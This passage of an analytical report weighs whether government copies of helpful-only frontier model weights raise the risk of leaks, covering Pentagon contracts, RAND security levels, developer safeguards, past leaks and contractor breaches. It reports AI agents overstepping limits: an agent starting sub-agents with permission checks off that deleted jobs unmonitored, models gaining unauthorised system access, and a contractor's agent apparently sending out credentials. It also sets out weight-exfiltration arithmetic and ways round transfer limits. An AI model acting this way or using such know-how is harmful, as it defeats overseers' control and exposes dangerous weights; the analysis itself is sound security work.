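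OpenAI says it rejected this wording in a draft, but Biddle's outlet, The Intercept, had asked for final contracts only, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document with this wording was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later said it was not the final version. The agreement of 27 February, which covers classified networks, still has a heading for the testing, evaluation and refinement of Mission Models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it.

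The phrase may well be gone, as both parties insist. The heading suggests that the deal still included a special model for national security work, and the public cannot see how it differs from the commercial one. Under the cloud-only terms, OpenAI would keep the weights even if the model refused very few requests. The document is therefore more relevant to whether governments want such models than to whether any government holds one.

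### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which now owns xAI, the developer of Grok), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some of the companies were still finalising the details at the time. The agreements cover the deployment of AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, published by the War Department (the administration's name for the Defense Department). The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) identifies the networks as Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 handles secret data (Breaking Defense, 2026), and level 7 is a semi-official label for more sensitive networks.

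A model deployed "on" a classified network could be running in its developer's cloud, in Amazon's or Microsoft's, or on the government's own machines. Several companies on the list sell cloud computing, so it is plausible that third parties hold the weights of at least some of the models. Vincent reported in September that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels differ between workspaces.

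*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, from the Pentagon's deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The only contract for classified networks among them was OpenAI's. The Intercept was waiting for the others, so more detail may come out. For now, the May announcement shows that Google and xAI agreed to deploy their AI on these networks, but not who holds the weights.

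The product names are no more informative. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that the Pentagon has added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to GenAI.mil. These names suggest government variants, but the weights may be unchanged.

The Pentagon's reaction to the Anthropic dispute probably increases the number of weight files on its networks. Michael told reporters in September that relying on one model had been a mistake and that the department's first aim was "to get multiple models". Having several models protects a military if a supplier withdraws or falls behind. But if the models run locally, there are also weight files from several developers to protect, perhaps managed by several contractors, and a thief would need to steal only one of those files.

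Ownership rules might also lead suppliers to hand weights to the government. The General Services Administration has proposed a rule that, according to Mondaq's guide, could give the government broad ownership of modifications and customisations that a supplier makes for it. An agency that owned the changes that turned a commercial model into a helpful-only one would not automatically hold the altered weights, but it would have a better case for demanding them, even from a supplier that had planned to host them.

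Custody matters much less if the weights are already public. Mistral, a French company, publishes the weights of many of its models, so anyone, including the French armed forces, could run one of those on their own machines. Leaking an unchanged copy would give no one new access. Custody still matters for models that Mistral keeps private and for any version that the armed forces have trained further.

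### Official evaluators

Government evaluators have the same reason as developers to want helpful-only models, but they rarely need the weights. They can query a helpful-only model on the developer's servers without copying its weights. Having the weights is useful for other work, such as examining a model's internal computations or testing how easily further training changes it.

Published descriptions of such work can be vague about who holds the weights. Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI studied whether AI could help novices carry out biology experiments, using insulin production in *E. coli* as a test. Los Alamos says OpenAI provided "AI models and insights into their functionality", which could mean ordinary accounts, an interface to a helpful-only version, or a copy of the weights. A study of novices who ask a model for help would need only an interface.

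The NSA also runs voluntary testing of models under an executive order of June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An intelligence agency that tests a model's skill at hacking would presumably prefer a version that does not refuse. But the testing programme does not establish that the NSA has such a version, or that it has any developer's weights.

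The public evidence confirms that a government site runs ordinary frontier weights and that evaluators work with developers' models, but not that a government holds helpful-only weights. Reports of evaluators "having access" to an unrestricted model should not count towards premise 2 unless they specify access to the weights file.

### What extra holders do to the chance of a leak

Suppose that a developer has a 5% chance of leaking a model's weights in a given year. It supplies the model to a government laboratory with a 1% chance and to two contractors with a 4% chance each. (These numbers are invented, and the laboratory's is low on the assumption that a nuclear site guards its machines well.) If the leaks are independent, the chance that at least one holder leaks is

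P = 1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − p<sub>n</sub>),

where each p is one holder's chance. Here that gives 1 − 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.96 × 0.96, or about 13%. The contractors account for most of the rise from 5%, since the developer and the laboratory alone would give only about 6%. Over three years at the same rates, the chance of at least one leak is about 35%, compared with 14% for the developer alone.

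The 13% estimate rests on a strong assumption, that the holders leak independently. All four might run the model with the same software, and one flaw in it could expose them all. The chance of at least one leak in a year could be as low as 5%, if the other three leaked only when the developer did, or as high as 14%, the sum of the four chances, if no two ever leaked in the same year. The estimate is therefore near the top of the possible range.

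The risk of theft from each holder may also change as more holders join. An intelligence service that wants the weights will look for the weakest holder, so a contractor's 4% might rise once the service learns that the contractor has them. Each delivery is another opportunity for theft, which may be why OpenAI sent guards with its briefcases.

How much of this applies depends on the arrangement. Access through an API adds no holder of the weights on the government's side. The Los Alamos deployment added at least one, Triad, and an enclave run jointly by two companies could add two. Premise 2 therefore depends partly on the developer and the agency, who decide how many extra terms go into the product.

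### Developers already keep helpful-only copies

A sceptic can object that dangerous helpful-only weights exist whether or not a government receives them. Anthropic made a helpful-only version of Opus 5 for its own tests, and other developers have the same reasons to make one. On this view, supplying a helpful-only model to a government only adds another holder, and anyone worried about theft should worry first about theft from the developer.

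The objection is right that a government copy makes a difference only if the developer's copy has not already leaked. Let d be the chance that the developer's helpful-only copy leaks within a year, and g the chance that at least one copy on the government's side does. If the two are independent, the government's copies raise the total chance of a leak by g(1 − d), so they add less risk when the developer's security is worse. With the invented figures above, g is about 8.8% and d is 5%, so the increase is about 8.3 percentage points. If developers guard their weights so badly that d is 50%, the increase is only 4.4 points.

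But 5% may be too high for a helpful-only copy, even if it is right for the developer's ordinary weights. The ordinary model has to run in every data centre that serves customers, whereas a helpful-only version for internal tests can stay on a few research machines. If d for that version were 2%, the three holders on the government's side would raise the total from 2% to about 11%. Sending out another copy therefore adds more risk for a developer that guards its test copy carefully.

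The copies are also needed for different lengths of time. A developer needs its test version only while running tests, and can delete it or lock it away afterwards. An agency that relies on a helpful-only model needs a copy that is ready to run every day, possibly for years, and that administrators can reach. The later years of that exposure matter less, because an old model loses value as better ones become freely available.

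An agency's weights may also differ from the developer's test version. If the agency has the model trained further on military tasks or classified data, its copy could be worth stealing even for someone who already has the test version.

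## How well AI developers protect weights from theft

Premise 3 is that a government's copies of a model can leak, through outside theft or through insiders and contractors. Any copy can leak, so the premise matters only if government copies add noticeably to the existing risk, which depends on how well developers protect their own copies.

The ordinary weights, which run in every data centre that serves customers, may be worth more to a thief than one would guess from the public product. Anthropic's September 2026 system card describes Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can reach directly, as two configurations of the same model, with identical weights. Only the safeguards around the model differ, so someone who stole Fable's weights would also have Mythos. Anthropic also made a helpful-only version during training, and some of its outside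 testers evaluate models that have not had harmlessness training.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers two more variants. One is a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals. The other is Claude Gov, which Anthropic describes as Claude post-trained for national security uses, including to refuse fewer requests that may be relevant to national security. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Gov had left open whether the change was in the weights, and this description indicates that at least part of it is. Claude Gov runs in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Its most capable version was built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 rather than Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model by then, so a thief would have got a model slightly behind the frontier.

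### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most people who discuss weight security use a scale from the US research organisation RAND (2024). RAND sorted attackers into five numbered classes by skill and resources, listed 38 ways to access a model's weights, and estimated which classes could carry out each one. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to hold off attackers in the class with the same number.

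| Level | Attackers it is meant to withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make an opportunistic attempt |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers, mostly state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The classes are cumulative, so an attacker in the fourth can do everything that one in the third can. They are also broad, and the third includes hackers, terrorists and unhappy employees, who differ in most ways but could do roughly the same amount of damage.

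RAND groups the 38 attack vectors into nine categories. Four concern ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, misusing someone's credentials, attacking the access-control system, and bypassing it, for instance by finding a less protected copy of the weights. A fifth covers methods specific to AI, such as collecting enough of a model's answers to train an imitation. The remaining four are unusual routes into data or networks (including air-gapped ones), physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people. Twelve of the 38 vectors are physical or depend on recruiting someone.

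RAND's experts rated how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND generally assigned the defences against a vector to the lowest security level at which the vector scored above 1. For example, if a vector scored 1 for the first three classes and 3 for the fourth, the defences against it would belong to SL4. Eight of the vectors were probably infeasible for the first three classes but feasible for one or both of the top two. A company that wants to go beyond SL3 therefore has to defend against methods it could previously ignore, as well as better-resourced attackers using the familiar ones.

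The scores come from expert judgement rather than a count of break-ins. RAND interviewed 32 people, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and held workshops where they could debate the estimates. Most commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors. RAND describes the published scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion rather than mathematical averages. The list of vectors has a firmer basis because RAND looked for evidence that someone had used each one in a real attack, although it included a few based only on expert testimony.

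The experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states, so the scale is least certain at SL4 and SL5, the levels that matter for espionage. They did agree that insiders were a significant source of risk. RAND gives several reasons why its estimates may understate the threat from states. One is that states can reuse methods they have already developed. If a way into a common web browser costs $500,000 to develop, a company might assume that only someone willing to spend that much to attack it would use it, but an intelligence service that has already developed the method for another target can use it again for very little.

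A security level doesn't translate into a probability of theft. Each score is a rough likelihood that a single operation could carry out one step of an attack on a hypothetical average technology company with only the most basic defences. A frontier developer has better defences but also attracts more attempts. If, for illustration, 20 serious, independent operations each had a 2% chance of getting the weights, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 33%. Nobody outside these companies knows the actual number of operations or their chance of success, so RAND's work cannot provide a value for d, the chance that the developer's own helpful-only copy leaks.

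### Where Anthropic and OpenAI stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at SL3 or just below it. According to Reuters' account of the story, carried by Daily Sabah, the rating came from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it independently.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (quoted in The Free Press Journal, 2026). She considers this well below what would stop a highly capable state such as China. The Free Press Journal also reports that the companies' safeguards may work against cybercriminals and other non-state attackers. That may be a little generous if the companies are below SL3, because SL3 is also the level meant to stop insiders.

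According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections (the third level of its own safety scale) to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who can combine several undiscovered flaws. Anthropic also says that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard of stopping these attackers. Its admission about its own protections is fairly strong evidence, since a company has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. Its claim about competitors is weaker evidence, because Anthropic presumably cannot inspect their systems and the claim makes it look no worse than they are.

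If "sophisticated insiders" includes administrators at the cloud companies that host Claude and some of Anthropic's own engineers, the exclusion covers many of the people who could most easily copy the weights.

The August report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing network traffic, a second person's approval for access to weights, hardware security keys, a list of the only programs allowed to run, and hourly identity checks for privileged users. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls, but it redacted the caveats and did not identify which six. There are good reasons not to publish a list of weaknesses, but outsiders can't tell whether, for example, the traffic limit covers every route out of the building or only most of them.

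According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic also disclosed an incident that raises doubts about how much its monitoring would catch. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Monitoring did not cover any of them, and staff found out only because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake, and has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass. Nothing suggests that the agents touched any weights. But if someone had copied a file from the same cluster, nothing would have gone missing, so staff would have had no reason to investigate.

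OpenAI tightened its security earlier, partly because it believed that the Chinese company DeepSeek had improperly copied its models by training on their answers. According to Babel's *FT*, a summary of a Financial Times story from July 2025, OpenAI moved much of its technology onto systems with no internet connection and put fingerprint scanners on some rooms. To protect the weights in particular, it blocked all internet connections except those it had specifically approved. It also cut the number of employees who knew about new algorithms, but this protects ideas more than weights, since an administrator can copy a model without knowing how it was trained. If the December rating is right, OpenAI was still no higher than SL3 more than a year after taking these steps.

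The companies have an evident reason for stopping there. Rosen told the Financial Times that going further would require them to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of their supply chains and restrict employees' access, all of which could slow down the work of improving models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought they "could do a lot more" and should be required to. Anthropic appears to accept the goal. The commentator thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's policy recommends that the whole industry protect against insiders, including the chief executive, and names SL4, which is at least one level above where Anthropic reportedly is.

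Anthropic also expects protecting weights to get harder, according to ai.rud.is. The company keeps adding computing from suppliers whose security varies, which gives attackers more targets. AI models also improve attackers' abilities faster than defenders improve their protections. Some direct evidence of this emerged in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude models running without cyber safeguards for a test gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents.

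Anthropic's other reason is that stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison as developers check customers more carefully and make it harder to copy a model through its answers. This affects the choice between permissions and helpful-only models, because revocable permissions work best when the developer watches accounts closely, which also gives a determined attacker more reason to steal the weights. That is a reason to protect weights better rather than to watch accounts less.

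The December rating's effect on the case against government copies depends on the thief. If a major state could steal a model from its developer in a top-priority operation, a government's copy of the same model gives that state little it couldn't already get. The extra copy matters more for criminals and ordinary spies, whom the developer can probably keep out but a careless contractor might not. Even a capable state might find a government's helpful-only copy easier to steal than the developer's test copy, if the developer guards the test copy carefully.

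### The record on confirmed thefts

The International AI Safety Report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. The December 2026 news does not appear to change that. According to newmoney's Greek summary of the *Financial Times* story, the assessments rate how well the companies' systems would resist an attack, and are not a finding that anyone has stolen a model.

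RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one leading model, and perhaps two, had already leaked irretrievably, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both companies had shared the weights with outsiders, and neither leak involved a break-in at the developer. Whether any leading model is known to have been stolen therefore depends on whether "theft" includes leaks by people who received the weights legitimately.

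Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so the only traces of a theft may be in network and access logs, which a skilled intruder will try to alter or avoid. RAND notes that most advanced intruders remain in a system for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of major state attacks they knew about had never become public.

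Companies that discover an intrusion may also keep it to themselves. According to SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, which summarises a New York Times report of July 2024, an outsider got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed technical details of its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the FBI or the public, who learned of the break-in only through the newspaper, more than a year later. Its reason was that the forum held no customer data. The forum was also separate from other internal systems and, as far as anyone has reported, held no weights.

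How much the silence is worth depends on the thief. Suppose that before looking at the record someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model, and a 10% chance that the public would have heard if one had. After hearing nothing, they should lower the 20% to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%,

which is hardly a change. Now suppose the thief is a criminal group that would sell or publish the weights, and that the public would hear about it 80% of the time. The same silence takes the estimate from 20% down to about 5%. These inputs are guesses, but the difference between the two results does not depend much on the exact figures. The record is decent evidence that no one has stolen frontier weights and spread them around, and poor evidence about intelligence services.

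### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

Weights have one natural protection, which is their size. RAND assumes that frontier models take up terabytes and will grow, and argues that this makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. If a model has N weights stored at b bytes each, and a connection carries r bits a second, then sending the whole file takes

t = 8Nb / r seconds.

A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte. A thief with an open connection at one gigabit a second, a normal office speed, could copy them in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

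Suppose instead that the developer allows only 10 gigabytes a day to leave the machines that hold the weights. Copying out the same file would then take 100 days. A model that produces text can work under quite a tight limit, because text takes up little data. At about six bytes a word, 10 gigabytes is enough for well over a million answers of a thousand words each.

The delay gives the developer more chances to notice the theft. If monitoring had a 1% chance of catching the transfer on any given day, it would have a 63% chance of catching it within 100 days, but only about a 1% chance if the transfer took one evening. The delay also shortens the time that the stolen model is better than freely available ones. If those would catch up in six months, a thief who spends 100 days on the transfer has lost more than half of that time. The thief usually can't use the model before the transfer finishes,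 because even most of a model's weights are not much use without the rest.

A thief can cut the transfer to 50 days by storing each weight in half a byte, though the model loses some quality. Sending pieces through 20 separate exits, each with its own limit of 10 gigabytes a day, takes only five days, so the limit has to apply to all exits combined. Developers also have legitimate reasons to send whole models across a network, such as opening a new data centre, and an attacker would obviously look for any exemption for those transfers.

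Limiting outgoing network traffic doesn't stop someone who can connect a drive to the right machine. A good portable drive can write a gigabyte a second, so copying a one-terabyte file takes about 17 minutes. Network monitoring can't detect the copying because nothing crosses the network. A developer therefore also needs to control which devices people can attach, who may enter the room, and who can read the file. RAND points out that most work with a model doesn't require the ability to read all of its weights. Researchers can send the model questions through an interface that doesn't give them access to the file, so only a few people need that access.

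Some people will always need more access, because machines fail and models have to be moved. Requiring two people to approve access makes it harder for an insider to act alone, but it doesn't help if the two collude or if an administrator can turn the rule off. All of these controls also work only on the developer's own systems. When OpenAI's representative carried o3's weights to Los Alamos on drives, with permission, any limits on OpenAI's network traffic could no longer protect that copy. Whoever receives a copy has to build the same protections again.

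## Leaks by contractors, customers and government insiders

The public knows of very few government copies of frontier weights, and nobody has reported a leak of one. The best available evidence about premise 3 therefore comes from how well other recipients have protected model weights, and how well agencies and their contractors have protected other secret software.

Weights can get out of an agency or a contractor in three ways. Outsiders can break in and steal them. Someone with access can take them deliberately, for money or out of conviction, or can copy or expose them without meaning any harm, perhaps by taking work home or giving a password to a piece of software. Each calls for a different defence, since a firewall doesn't stop an administrator from copying weights to a portable drive, and vetting people for loyalty does little to stop loyal employees from taking shortcuts.

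### Model weights leaked by their recipients

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. It did not publish the weights, but according to Fortune (2023) it made them available to approved researchers and government organisations. On 3 March someone put the weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others.

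The largest LLaMA model has 65 billion weights. At two bytes each, they are 130 gigabytes, which an office connection of one gigabit a second can send in about 17 minutes. Meta got Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, to remove copies that users had posted there, but it could not remove the ones people had already downloaded.

Nobody has publicly identified the uploader. An approved researcher may have leaked the weights on purpose, or passed them to a colleague who did. In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them (U.S. Senate, 2023). With enough recipients, a leak becomes likely even if each one is quite trustworthy.

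The senators also complained that LLaMA refused very little. ChatGPT declined to write a note in which the sender pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, but LLaMA wrote it. Meta had only pretrained LLaMA, so it had no refusal training to remove. It was not a helpful-only model, because it also did not reliably follow instructions, but Stanford researchers cheaply fine-tuned a small version to do so, producing a chatbot called Alpaca. Stanford soon took the chatbot offline, but the LLaMA weights stayed in circulation.

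The senators worried about fraud and malware, but the misuse they could cite of LLaMA itself was mild, such as people automating their Tinder conversations. In July Meta published a newer model, Llama 2, for anyone to download. For less than five months, therefore, the leak gave people something they could not otherwise get.

The Mistral leak began with a customer. Around 28 January 2024, according to VentureBeat, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model to Hugging Face that came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one test. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was his company's and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The file was a compressed copy of an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2, and it carried a watermark that evidently did not deter the employee from leaking it.

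Mensch left a comment under the file suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but he did not demand its removal. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the company appeared to have no plans to remove it. Mistral gives away the weights of many of its models, so it had less to lose than an agency with a secret model would. But an employee of a government contractor could leak weights in the same way, on purpose and with no hostile motive.

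In April 2026, members of a private Discord chat gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg report described in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and had limited it to about 40 companies. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was, partly from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. No one is reported to have obtained the weights.

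The group could send requests to the model but had no copy of it, so "leaked" is misleading. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a vendor's environment, and The Next Web reports that the company had no evidence that the access extended beyond it. The group got in by combining an insider's access with information that outsiders had stolen elsewhere. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story on 21 April, which suggests that nobody was watching the environment very closely.

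Anthropic at least had the power to shut the model off, which Meta did not have with LLaMA. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic disabled two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer in June 2026 to comply with a government directive about foreign users.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access to Mythos, and that unauthorised use "was bound to happen". He also inferred that China must have got in already. That is a guess, since the Discord group had a contractor among its members and a foreign intelligence service may not have had one to help it.

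### Stolen government hacking tools

Governments have much longer experience with another kind of dangerous file, the exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in a program to get into a computer. Intelligence agencies collect exploits for flaws that the program's maker has not yet discovered, and some of these have leaked.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. On 14 April 2017 it published EternalBlue, which let an attacker take over a Windows computer across a network without its user clicking anything. Four weeks later, hackers whom the US government has linked to North Korea used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and English hospitals cancelled some 19,000 appointments.

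NotPetya followed on 27 June. It spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and permanently scrambled their data. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks, and put the losses of three of NotPetya's American victims at nearly $1 billion. NotPetya also spread by stealing passwords from the machines it infected, so the leaked exploits do not account for all of this damage.

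The public still does not know how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. They may have broken into an NSA server, or an insider may have given them the tools. While looking for the source, investigators found people who had copied secret files, though no one has shown that these people shared them.

Harold Martin, a contractor with a top secret clearance, took classified material home for about twenty years. Prosecutors said agents seized roughly 50 terabytes of data from him, not all of it classified. Fifty copies of a one-terabyte model would take up about the same space. A judge sentenced him to nine years in prison in 2019, but prosecutors never charged him with passing anything on. Nghia Pho, an NSA developer who also took classified material home, received five and a half years in 2018.

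Peter Williams made the best-documented sale by a contractor's insider. He was general manager of Trenchant, a division of the defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, he stole at least eight exploit components meant only for the US government and select allies. SecurityWeek's *Ex-US Defense Contractor Executive Jailed for Selling Exploits to Russia*, citing court documents, dates the thefts from April 2022 to June 2025.

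Williams sold the components to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. He also agreed to provide paid support afterwards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days*. In the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, U.S. Attorney Jeanine Pirro put the price at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and said the tools could have given Russia access to millions of devices.

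In February 2026 a federal judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, a house and luxury items, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026). Williams admitted costing his employer an estimated $35 million. He pleaded guilty, so no trial tested that figure. The US Treasury sanctioned the broker, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*.

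For about three years, Williams stole from the business he was running. According to SecurityWeek, he reportedly blamed a Trenchant developer for a leak of exploits and fired the developer. A rule requiring a manager to approve all copying would do little to stop theft by that manager.

### Where the comparison with exploits fails

Software makers can patch the flaw that an exploit uses. Microsoft released a patch for the EternalBlue flaw on 14 March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit and two months before WannaCry. The victims were mostly organisations that had not installed the patch. L3Harris's customers could likewise make the stolen Trenchant tools useless by telling software makers about the flaws, though the customers could then no longer use the tools either.

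Developers cannot patch a stolen model, because the thief decides whether to install updates. A model that is good at hacking can also keep finding new flaws after software makers fix the old ones.

Defenders can, however, patch the flaws that a model would find. Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. If defenders search widely used software with an equally good model before a thief does, the stolen copy is less useful to the thief. Patching helps only against cyberattacks, not against a model that helps someone make a pathogen, and it depends on people installing the patches, which many did not do in 2017.

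Exploits are easier to lose than weights, because using an exploit means sending it to an enemy's computer. An agency that uses a model to plan an attack doesn't send the model's weights to the target. The security company Symantec concluded in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared, and may have picked them up from an NSA attack. Exploits are also small files that run on ordinary computers, while running a frontier model takes expensive hardware.

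But an exploit's owner has a stronger reason to protect it than a model's owner does. Once an exploit leaks, its owner can no longer rely on it, which probably accounts for much of the $35 million that Williams cost his employer. A model works just as well for an agency after a thief copies it, and other people bear most of the harm. The agency or contractor may therefore spend less on protecting a model than the harm to others would justify.

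### Contractors and agency networks in 2026

The US government relies on contractors to build and run many of its systems. MeriTalk's *Accenture Lands $821M for War Data Platform Integration* reports that Accenture Federal Services recently won an order worth up to $821 million to help connect data across the Pentagon. People who do this work often need administrative access, which someone would also need to copy weights.

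On 29 October 2026 WIRED reported that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, to a live Pentagon system used by several intelligence agencies. International Business Times UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) summarises the report. The contractor's credentials gave the agent administrative access, and it ran for about two months. It appears to have sent those credentials, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website that the US standards agency NIST had flagged as high-risk.

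The contractor apparently wanted to save time. The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026) reports that, according to WIRED's source, the contractor handed over the login details to automate writing code and setting up cloud servers. If the source is right, this was carelessness rather than espionage.

Accenture said the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit", but did not say who investigated them or whether it denied that the agent had been connected at all. The Pentagon declined to comment. TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* describes the credential leak as confirmed, but WIRED's sources did not go that far. No one has reported that an attacker used the credentials.

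The network was NIPRNet, which is connected to the internet and carries unclassified data. WIRED found no indication that anyone had accessed a classified system, and nothing suggests that the compromised system held model weights. But two months of administrative access would be long enough to steal weights. Copying one terabyte over 60 days requires only about 1.5 megabits a second, less than a typical video stream.

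According to The Vanguard USA, WIRED noted that the Pentagon often tests tools on NIPRNet before moving them to classified networks. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, warned that malicious code could behave normally on NIPRNet and then do harm on the classified networks. An air gap would still make it hard for that code to send out a terabyte of weights, but the code could weaken the controls that stop an insider from copying them to a drive.

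A week before WIRED's story, the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a contractor with a top secret clearance, and prosecutors charged him with unlawfully transmitting national defence information. They allege that he read classified intelligence reports that had nothing to do with his job and gave them to his girlfriend, a journalist. According to The Straits Times' *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend’s Substack* (2026), investigators say at least five of her 2026 articles matched the reports. The charge is unproven, and his public defender declined to comment.

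The evidence against Brinksman includes database logs and records of when he swiped his badge. If the charge is true, the logs helped investigators trace the leaker, but only after the articles had come out. Logs could also help trace someone who published model weights, but if a spy kept the weights secret, investigators would have no publication to prompt them to check the logs.

On 5 October the FBI removed a contractor after a failure to install a security patch exposed sensitive information about thousands of its employees. International Business Times UK reported that, according to Reuters' sources, Accenture managed the platform. The hacking group ShinyHunters claimed to have used the flaw, which would mean that a contractor's carelessness let outsiders steal the data.

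In November the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence discovered a breach of an unclassified system that analysts use to study news and social media. Hackaday (2026), drawing on reports by Nextgov and the New York Times, says that early signs pointed to China and that the intruders did not reach classified systems. They are believed to have used ARTEX, an AI-driven attack tool that the FBI had warned about a week earlier. That month the Agriculture Department and the Treasury's financial crimes unit also reported intrusions. These breaches suggest that unclassified government networks are a poor place to keep model weights that a foreign state wants.

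Hackaday also describes a test of inference providers, companies that run AI models for other businesses. HD Moore, a security researcher, sent nearly two million prompts containing traceable fake secrets and found that intruders had breached at least three providers. The intruders copied customers' requests, but Moore did not report that they took any weights. Providers must hold the weights of the models they run, however, so an agency that chooses one based on price could expose its weights to a similar breach.

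ProPublica discovered that Microsoft was using engineers in China to service sensitive US government systems. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended the practice for Pentagon cloud systems in August 2025, saying it had exposed the department to unacceptable risk, and ordered an investigation. Neither account mentions model weights, but a developer that had placed its weights on such a system probably would not have known who was maintaining it.

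### What US rules require of contractors

A Pentagon contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors that hold sensitive government data on their own computers to follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements. These include multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), logs of what users do, and limits on portable drives. Contractors must also report a qualifying cyber incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it.

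For years contractors mostly assessed their own cybersecurity. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, is the Pentagon's programme for checking it. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, Level 2 has the 110 in SP 800-171, and Level 3 adds 24 more to defend against advanced attackers. The Pentagon began putting CMMC into contracts on 10 November 2025, at first mainly with self-assessments. It scheduled wider checks by outside assessors to start on 10 November 2026, and expected more than 76,000 companies to need an outside assessment eventually.

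The available evidence on compliance is not encouraging. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found weaknesses at nine contractors, including a lack of multi-factor authentication and poor control of portable drives. In a 2025 survey for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services and could benefit from reports of poor readiness, about 1% of contractors felt fully prepared for a CMMC assessment.

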